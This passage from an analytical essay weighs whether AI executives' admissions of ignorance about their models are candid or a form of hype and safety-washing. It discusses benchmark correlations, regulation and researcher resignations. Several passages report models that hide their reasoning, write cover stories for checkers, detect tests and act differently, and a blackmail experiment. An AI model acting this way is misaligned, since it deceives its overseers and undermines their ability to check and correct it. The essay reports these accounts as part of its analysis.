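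Anyone who reads English can see what xAI wanted from that sentence and argue with it, without knowing what any neuron does. Salvaggio says the same of the criteria a company uses to judge its training data, and of any changes it makes to a user's text before the model receives it or to the model's answer before the user sees it. These are all decisions that people made. He agrees with the comparison to the human brain that Altman made in Geneva, but he complains that people outside the industry do not know which rules the models follow, and this, he writes, is "just a policy decision".

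The distinction is sound, and an admission of ignorance can mislead in this way. A journalist who asks why a chatbot gave a slanted answer may hear that nobody fully understands how these models choose their words. That would be true, but it would leave out a system prompt that might explain most of the slant. There is less evidence that companies do this on purpose. Altman avoided Thompson's question about synthetic data by changing the subject rather than pleading ignorance, and Amodei called for disclosure rules in the same essay as his famous admission. Even if companies don't intend to mislead anyone, people who have often heard that nobody understands AI may not think to ask for information that is available.

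Transparency also has limits. Someone who has read Grok's instructions knows what xAI asked the model to do, but would still have to test it to find out what it says about vaccines or elections.

### Strategic ignorance

The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies how powerful people benefit from not knowing things. In *The Unknowers*, McGoey (2019) describes how the heads of companies and governments repeatedly plead ignorance to avoid blame. Rupert Murdoch, for example, said in 2011 that he had known nothing about the phone hacking at his British newspapers. McGoey told New Humanist that she calls ignorance strategic when people use "the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power.

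An earlier article, *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012), describes how strategic ignorance can help people command resources, deny liability after a crisis and assert expertise when outcomes are unpredictable. McGoey studied Ketek, a Sanofi-Aventis antibiotic that the US Food and Drug Administration licensed and that was linked to liver failure. She found that in drug regulation, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to claim that they knew the least.

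Of these uses, the denial of liability fits the AI companies' admissions worst. Murdoch claimed ignorance after the scandal broke, about facts that people in his own company knew, whereas Amodei spoke in advance about something that nobody at any company knows. A developer that has publicly warned of harmful behaviour may also find it harder to claim surprise when the behaviour occurs. The other two uses fit better, because a person who announces that a technology is dangerous and poorly understood is well placed to advise governments on it and to raise money for studying it. This doesn't make the announcement false, since a volcanologist's accurate warnings could bring the same benefits.

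*How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* quotes McGoey's longer academic definition, which includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information". An outsider could in principle check for that by looking for a company that cancelled a worrying test or arranged for nobody senior to see the results. In McGoey's account, Tony Blair did something similar when he pressed for an end to an investigation into bribery at the arms company BAE Systems. OpenAI did the opposite in August 2026, when it built a second hacking test because the first might have given a flattering or inaccurate picture of Astra. That is only one case, though, and OpenAI itself chose to describe it.

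McGoey admits that the most successful examples of strategic ignorance are never detected, which is a difficulty for the theory. A critic can therefore suspect any company of it and never have to withdraw the charge. She also says that strategic ignorance is not always bad, because social movements have often succeeded by exposing how little a dominant group knew. When an executive admits that the company cannot explain its own model, its opponents can use the admission in the same way.

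### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined after hotels began asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. One person working on AI ethics says people in the field were using "safety-washing" by 2018, but it spread after Adam Scholl (2022) proposed it that July in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a small butterfly reserve in California that the oil company Chevron owned and featured in expensive television advertisements. His AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate other software and presented this as the safest route to general intelligence.

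A later forum post, *Beware safety washing*, defines safety-washing more broadly as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it is not. One tactic it lists is setting up a safety team and featuring it in the media without giving it much power. A commenter objected that safety-washing is much harder to establish than greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but experts disagree about what would make AI safe, so the word could become a "bludgeon" against people with a different research plan. The author thought this was a good point.

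Unlike most people who complain about hype, these critics write on forums where many believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they object that the companies are doing too little about the risk.

### Capability presented as safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, for cases in which "capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements". The team, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, devised a test for when this could happen. AI researchers measure both capability and safety with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. If more capable models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its safety score simply by building a bigger model.

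The researchers first gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the weighting of the twelve columns, PC₁, along which the models differ most. Each model *i* then gets a single score:

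capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure they used is Spearman's correlation. For *n* models with no ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

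ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and fully reversed rankings would give −100%.

The researchers arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer. They regarded a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

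| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts, in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
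| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could truthfully report progress on the first four in the table just by training a larger model. That would be misleading because, on the last two, larger models flattered users more and knew more about biological weapons.

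The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, mixes calibration with accuracy, so the first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

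They also write that Google DeepMind has reported results on one set of questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as a measure of safety, although BBQ's designers presented that set only as a point of comparison. It supplies the facts needed for an answer, so it mostly tests reading. The other set leaves those facts out, so a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype.

Ren and colleagues do not assume that anyone means to deceive. The causes they mention include public relations, grant applications and the habit of counting anything a safety team publishes as safety research. A high correlation also does not make an improvement worthless. A model that repeats fewer medical myths only because it is bigger is still safer in that respect, though the company deserves no extra credit for it.

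Their test provides little evidence about admissions of ignorance, or about the research that the companies offer in response. It left out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because that field had no well-established benchmarks. The correlations therefore can't show whether Anthropic's interpretability work is safety-washing.

### Warnings in place of restraint

Most people now have the broader accusation in mind, that AI companies confess ignorance and set up research teams instead of showing restraint. That accusation was easy to make in June 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within a single fortnight, both companies published papers warning that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control or regulate it. In the same fortnight, both released their most powerful models so far, offered developers free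 tools to encourage use, and confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Stan wrote that the tension was "hard to miss", and expected public ownership to pressure the companies to grow even faster.

The timing is awkward, but it fits more than one explanation. A company might behave this way because it did not believe its own warnings, or because it believed them but thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival. Even sincere warnings can be safety-washing, because the public is misled if the warnings earn trust and the products get no safer. The accusation therefore depends on whether the companies also held back models, paid for safety research or gave their safety teams veto power, and a fortnight of announcements is too little evidence to settle that.

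By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for slower development, but they had made opposite decisions about raising money. Altman said going public would be "ill-advised", according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, while Anthropic pressed on with its plans in the hope of a $2 trillion valuation.

### Regulatory capture

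On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, who had designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, answered Amodei that evening. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), Sacks told the companies to "go ahead", since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed anyone else's permission.

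This is a good challenge to any company that warns of danger and asks the government to act first. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that keep going, and the danger remains. Amodei made this argument again on 30 November, when he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The reply is weaker when all the leading companies say on the same day that they want to slow down, though rivals can easily break a promise to each other, and it does not bind companies that never made it.

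Sacks also calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) similarly suggests that the companies may want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

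Sacks gave the most specific version in October, when he wrote about a bill then circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for the true frontier companies, but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters (roughly, its weights) times the number of tokens in its training data. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will be able to afford to train such a model, and the cost of audits will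 be a bigger burden for them than for Anthropic. The objection is fair, but Congress could meet it by raising the threshold over time.

Amodei's plan of 30 November is harder to explain as a barrier to newcomers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main proposals, which include independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. The wait would mainly affect companies, including Anthropic, whose models are already good enough to do such work. It could still suit Anthropic, because delaying all the leading companies equally tends to preserve their ranking. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

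The charge of regulatory capture is in tension with the charge that companies plead ignorance to avoid regulation. Pasquale's opponents said their systems were too complex to regulate, whereas Amodei says his company's systems need regulation because they are so poorly understood. Each charge could be right about a different company. But if a critic treats both resisting rules and requesting them as proof of self-interest, a company has no way to show good faith. It is more useful to ask whom a proposed rule would bind and what a company would have to prove under it.

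On the same day as Amodei's plan, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This treats ignorance as a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, which is roughly what Kroll wanted, rather than as an apology in advance. The proposal would bind OpenAI only if a government or the other companies adopted it.

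*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval. Under strict liability, a company would pay for harm its product caused whether or not it understood the product, so pleading ignorance would not protect it. But the company would pay only after the harm was done, and once damages exceeded everything it owned, increasing them further would do little more to deter it.

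## The view that the admissions are candid warnings

A company can benefit from saying that it does not understand its models, and the statement can still be true. People who take the admissions as candid warnings can accept much of the criticism that they inspire awe, provide excuses and bring companies influence. They think the companies are describing a real gap in knowledge that the public needs to hear about.

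### The same claim from people with nothing to sell

The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, led more than 100 experts in writing it, with advisers from over 30 countries. They conclude that researchers still understand little about the inner workings of models, that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They agree with Amodei about inner workings and concede more about testing than Altman did in Geneva, when he called the behaviour of OpenAI's systems extremely well characterised.

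Bengio often warns of catastrophe himself, so a critic may not regard him as neutral. Sceptics of the industry are more credible here, and some agree on the central point. Salvaggio attacks the myth of the black box but accepts that a real one exists. Josh Marshall, who distrusts both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, grants in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that language models "work in unpredictable ways".

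Anyone with enough computing power can also check part of the claim. Several companies publish the weights of capable models, so someone who doubts that the ignorance is real can download one, try to explain how it reached an answer, and use the explanation to predict what it will do when the question changes. Researchers have produced partial explanations, such as Anthropic's trace of how one of its own models got from Dallas to Austin. Although explaining a whole large model would make a researcher famous, nobody has done it.

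According to the philosopher Jamie Whyte, people commit the "motive fallacy" when they think they can refute a claim by exposing the speaker's interest in it. A dentist earns money from every filling, but that doesn't affect whether a tooth is decayed, so a patient who doubts the diagnosis should ask to see the X-ray.

Motive does matter when outsiders cannot check a claim. If a company would say the same thing whether or not it was true, its statement is not evidence either way, and listeners should rely on other evidence. There is strong independent evidence that nobody can fully trace how a large model reaches its answers, but much weaker evidence for claims about models that only employees have used.

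Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a late-November Axios report in which more than two dozen people described debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some of these models appear to hide their reasoning, or to write a cover story for whoever is checking it. Parekh adds that insiders use far more computing power than customers do. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most generous $200 subscription would have allowed. Outsiders can't repeat such a run, so they have to rely on what insiders say, which makes the insiders' interests relevant. Those interests don't suggest a sales pitch here, because some of the sources said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and a marketing department would not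 ask them to say that.

Critics discount even outsiders' agreement with the companies, because academics who study language models often trained alongside the companies' researchers, and many share a vocabulary in which models have "goals" and can "go rogue". Agreement among people who learned the same ideas in the same places is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. This is a good objection to shared forecasts of catastrophe, which depend on those ideas, but it does little to weaken the claim that nobody can trace a model's answers, because people who reject the vocabulary accept that claim too.

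Critics can also accept that a statement is true and ask why the company chose to make it. On 1 September 2026 Altman wrote that nobody fully understands the consequences of AI's growing capability. He could have written, just as truthfully, that nobody fully understands how Astra reaches its answers, or that OpenAI had not disclosed Astra's design. Asking why he chose the statement he did does not commit the motive fallacy, because the question does not use his motive as a reason to reject the statement.

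### Alchemy

In December 2017, at one of the main annual conferences on machine learning, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize for a paper that he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had advanced metallurgy and glass-making, he said, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that affected health care or public debate. He read out an email from an engineer whose model's error rate had jumped from under 25% to almost 100% when another team changed how some underlying software rounded numbers.

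One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that many neural networks include. The program takes the values *x* that a neuron produces for a batch of training examples, subtracts their average μ and divides by their spread σ. It then rescales the result using two numbers, γ and β, which the network learns:

y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Networks with this step usually train much faster. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, explained in 2015 that each layer has to keep adjusting as the layers before it change, and that normalising steadies each layer's inputs. Rahimi complained that researchers repeated this explanation without good evidence for it. Within months, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested it. They added random noise after the normalising step, which made the layers' inputs less steady than in a network without normalisation, and the network still trained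 almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. The technique worked and engineers everywhere relied on it, but the standard explanation was wrong, or at best a small part of the truth.

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied that Rahimi's comparison was insulting and wrong. He pointed out that people built telescopes and steam engines before they had a theory to explain them. The two men disagreed about whether researchers were being careless, but both assumed that deep learning did not yet have such a theory.

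The exchange is useful evidence because neither man was addressing customers. Google and Facebook were already making money from deep learning in advertising and translation, but telling a hall full of experts that their methods may break when somebody changes the rounding is a poor way to promote the technology. The debate gives only limited support to the view that today's statements are candid, because Rahimi was mostly talking about why training works, while Altman's and Amodei's best-known admissions are about other things. It also doesn't explain why chief executives now say in public what researchers used to say to each other.

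The chief executives' own records offer some evidence of whether they are sincere. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the survival of humanity. In 2016 Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later co-founded Anthropic, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a sober paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase it was never told to avoid. The AI researcher Finbarr Timbers argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's warnings are sincere. The 2016 paper supports him, since a worry that two founders put in print five years before the company existed is hard to explain as advertising for it. A critic could reply that the worry later helped both companies recruit staff and raise money, so their founders have had little reason to question it, even if they sincerely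 believe it.

### Two resignations

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

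Coxon's claim was about what his colleagues believe, which a colleague is well placed to report, and others at Anthropic confirmed it. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Fortune, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two more safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and that Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Their support is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that the belief is right. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a personal judgement, with no published calculation that an outsider could check.

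Leaving cost Coxon money. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares outright, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably kept their shares. An insincere person would be less willing to give up the money, which makes Coxon's resignation a costly signal. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. If talk of doom helps to sell AI, as Serazio thinks, Coxon's post may have made those shares more valuable. If it frightens investors, he lost money on those shares too.

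He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies in a race are under pressure to cut corners. He had worked with frightened colleagues and with models that, he said, "know when they're being tested", but he did not accuse the company of misconduct. That restraint makes him more credible, but it also limits what his resignation can show.

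The size of Coxon's audience does not strengthen the case that the admissions are candid. His post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to growing public anger about data centres. He also describes how repeated exposure can make a warning seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

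David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is harder to interpret as advertising. He had worked there for three and a half years and had overseen the public safety reports for 12 product launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that the industry had not even managed to define alignment, its word for training AI to respect human values. He also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once in use.

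Robinson mostly blamed haste. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's error from causing a catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson argued the companies do not know how to do this but others do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Nothing in Robinson's account makes the models sound magical, and a customer who read it might reasonably conclude that OpenAI's products were badly made.

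Robinson probably gave up less money than Coxon, because he had been at OpenAI long enough for much of his equity to vest. His value as a witness comes more from his background and his initial doubts. Marshall notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a product of Silicon Valley, and that he joined OpenAI in 2023 doubting both the boosters and the doomsayers. Three years later he could no longer rule out that the people who feared a catastrophe were right. Marshall found him worth listening to, but suspected that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, and thought he could hear them when Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior".

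Serazio's objection applies even to sincere warnings, because he thinks that the same warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". TechCrunch's editors disagreed about this in September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised their discussion in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), an article on whether AI companies that warn of doomsday are worried or showing off. Kirsten Korosec held much the same view as Serazio. Anthony Ha thought Coxon differed from the executives because he had sacrificed his job for his opinion. Sean O'Kane said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face did not look like polished publicity, and gave the impression that companies did not fully control their models. O'Kane is surely right about the incidents, because no company would break into another one for publicity. Executives' later statements could still be publicity, since they have time to choose their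 words.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. In the text, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary.

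This is a milder admission of ignorance than Amodei's, because a reader could take it to mean that developers understand today's models. Some signatories were franker in their own comments. One Google DeepMind researcher wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

Most signatories risked little by signing. Amodei signed, along with several of Anthropic's other co-founders, so a junior researcher there who signed was publicly agreeing with the boss. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By one count that thezvi quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about one in ten Anthropic employees signed, compared with one in thirty at OpenAI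 and one in fifty at Google.

Some people evidently did expect signing to harm them. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when 267 of the signatures, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Those employees may have feared for their careers or just wanted privacy, but by withholding their names they avoided most of the risk that would have made their signatures persuasive. Coxon signed under his own name, but he lost his shares because he resigned six weeks later, not because he signed.

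A real slowdown might have reduced the value of many signatories' shares, so the request was not obviously in their own interest. But they asked only for the means to slow down later, and they disagreed about whether anyone should use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

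Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He said the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models that escape from tests today or to future machines that wipe out humanity. The blogger thezvi, who supports the statement, agrees that its drafters were vague on purpose but thinks they were right, because this let more people sign. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that concern is common inside the companies, though it is only weak evidence of how strong that concern is.

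The companies also had a business reason to support it. Fortune (2026) points out that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules, and that Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply. A company in that position might welcome an orderly international process even if it didn't consider its models dangerous.

### Candour and the alternative

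In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to plan their response to research linking smoking to cancer. The next month they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to pay for research. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the major companies had deceived the public for decades.

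AI companies look good by this standard. Amodei publishes under his own name the kind of admission that a tobacco lawyer made in a private memo. But the cigarette companies claimed ignorance too. In the "Frank Statement" they said that the authorities did not agree on what causes lung cancer, and Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Exxon publicly stressed how uncertain climate models were, although its own scientists had predicted global warming accurately since the late 1970s, as Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023. These companies claimed ignorance to make a danger seem smaller, whereas AI executives claim it while telling people that the danger is real. The cigarette companies' promise of research also did nothing to slow their sales, and critics of safety-washing suspect the same of AI companies.

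A frank tone therefore proves little, and comparing public statements with private ones is more informative. Documents that came out in lawsuits contradicted what the tobacco companies had told their customers. What has leaked from OpenAI and Anthropic so far, such as the fears that employees described to Axios in November, matches the public warnings and, if anything, shows more alarm. This counts in favour of candour, though later leaks or lawsuits could change that.

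Defenders of the admissions also worry about what happens if the public treats candour as marketing. A company that published a bad test result would then attract suspicion both for the danger and for announcing it, while a company that never ran the test would attract none. Anthropic faced some of this suspicion after it published the blackmail experiment. Candour also helps politicians who want to restrict the companies' products, which would make it a strange marketing plan. The day after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the admissions of "the very people building this technology" and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

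This argument is a reason to welcome honest admissions, but it doesn't help people identify them. It also assumes that without voluntary candour there would be silence, but a government could make disclosure compulsory or protect the people who speak up. Aviation, which Robinson also holds up as a model, does some of both. American investigators can compel evidence after a crash. NASA has also run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to it can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The scheme works whether pilots report out of conscience or to avoid the penalty.

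## Whether talk of mystery and danger inflates what people believe AI can do

A candid warning can still mislead people. An executive may honestly say that AI is dangerous and poorly understood, and listeners may come away believing that the company's models can do things they can't. The warning would then have the effect of hype, even if the executive didn't intend it. This happens only if the warning raises people's estimate of what AI can do and leaves that estimate higher than the facts justify. Critics tend to argue that such talk raises the estimate, but they only assume that the estimate ends up too high.

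### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as some critics fear. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

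The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, and by 0.25 in the third, with 4,800 Americans that June. The average would rise by that much if about one reader in four moved up by one point. The headlines did not consistently make people worry less about present harms.

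The effect did not clearly spread to other beliefs. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment but by only 0.12 in the third, and the smaller rise could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look like real effects by chance even if the headlines did nothing (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

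So frightening news does seem to raise one kind of estimate a little. Some of the rise may come from reading about AI at all, since the control group read nothing. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and Hoes and Gilardi came to doubt that it measured only one thing. A person who thinks AI is more capable of ending civilisation need not think it is any better at office work, as in Serazio's joke about the work emails. Hoes and Gilardi collected ratings of AI's benefits and power, but they designed their analysis to test whether one worry crowds out another. They did not measure trust in AI companies, willingness to pay or investment.

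### Magic without power

Marketing research offers more evidence about mystery. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of who wants to use AI. They mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener on it. Most people the researchers polled expected the opposite, and all 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

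Across 27 countries, people were less receptive to AI where AI expertise was more common, even after controlling for income, schooling and life expectancy. The researchers also gave 234 undergraduates a 25-question test about AI. Students who got ten fewer answers right were, on average, about half a point more willing on a five-point scale to let a chatbot write their assignments. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, those who got ten fewer answers right leaned about one point further on a seven-point scale towards preferring an AI to a human for jobs such as designing a business plan or thinking up a funny story.

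Tully and colleagues attribute this to some people seeing AI as magical. When an AI predicts which jokes people will laugh at, someone who knows about pattern-matching sees no need to credit it with a sense of humour, but someone who doesn't may conclude that it has one, feel awe, and want to use it.

Their fifth study, of 1,000 people online, is the most relevant to hype because participants were asked separately about magic, ability and fear. This time the test had 17 questions. The table shows how people with five fewer correct answers differed on average.

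| What people reported, on seven-point scales | With five fewer correct answers |
|---|---|
| Readiness to adopt AI | 0.2 higher |
| AI seems magical | 0.65 higher |
| AI inspires awe | 0.7 higher |
| AI is capable of tasks such as writing a news article or piloting a plane | 0.35 lower |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | 0.45 higher |

People who knew less about AI found it more magical but thought it less capable. This fits poorly with critics' claim that mystery sells AI by making it seem powerful. If mystery does sell AI, it may do so through awe, which people can feel without thinking AI more capable.

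Fear doesn't seem to have made AI more appealing either. When the researchers controlled for people's fears and their views of AI's ability, the link between knowing little about AI and wanting it grew stronger. People who knew less apparently liked AI despite fearing it.

In the representative sample, seeing AI as magical also accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the difference in preferences between less and more knowledgeable people. In the last study, 1,006 people considered either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. Less knowledgeable people were keener than more knowledgeable people on using AI for the first kind of task, but the reverse was true for the second. Hacking, the subject of some of the loudest warnings of 2026, is arguably more like fact-checking.

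Critics can still use some of these findings. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, and they suggest that companies selling to less knowledgeable customers might promote "an aura of magic", which would give companies that followed the suggestion a reason to keep their products mysterious. But the researchers measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them about it, so other differences between more and less knowledgeable people could explain part of the result. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Tomaino and colleagues that points the other way. Customers rejected by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they learned its overall goal.

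Neither team directly tested whether talk of mystery and danger works as hype. To do that, a researcher would describe the same product to everyone, but tell randomly assigned groups either that its makers can explain how it works, that nobody can, or that it may be dangerous. The researcher would then measure how far people trust the product, what they would pay for it and whether they would invest in its maker. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people were told about AI's dangers but measured none of those outcomes. Tully and colleagues measured how open people are to AI, including their trust in companies that use it, but didn't vary what people were told about its dangers or about whether anyone can explain it.

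### The Mythos warning

Events in 2026 provided a rougher test. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their own systems, and offered them up to $100 million worth of use.

Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model got attention. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) describes officials in several countries meeting banks to assess the danger, and the White House was weighing rules for the release of new models by early May. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that big companies and governments were "clamoring" for access to Mythos and a similar OpenAI model. It is hard to tell how much of this demand came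 from the warning and how much from the model. The companies and governments wanted to see what they would face once attackers had similar tools, and they had little reason to care about that unless the model could do roughly what Anthropic said.

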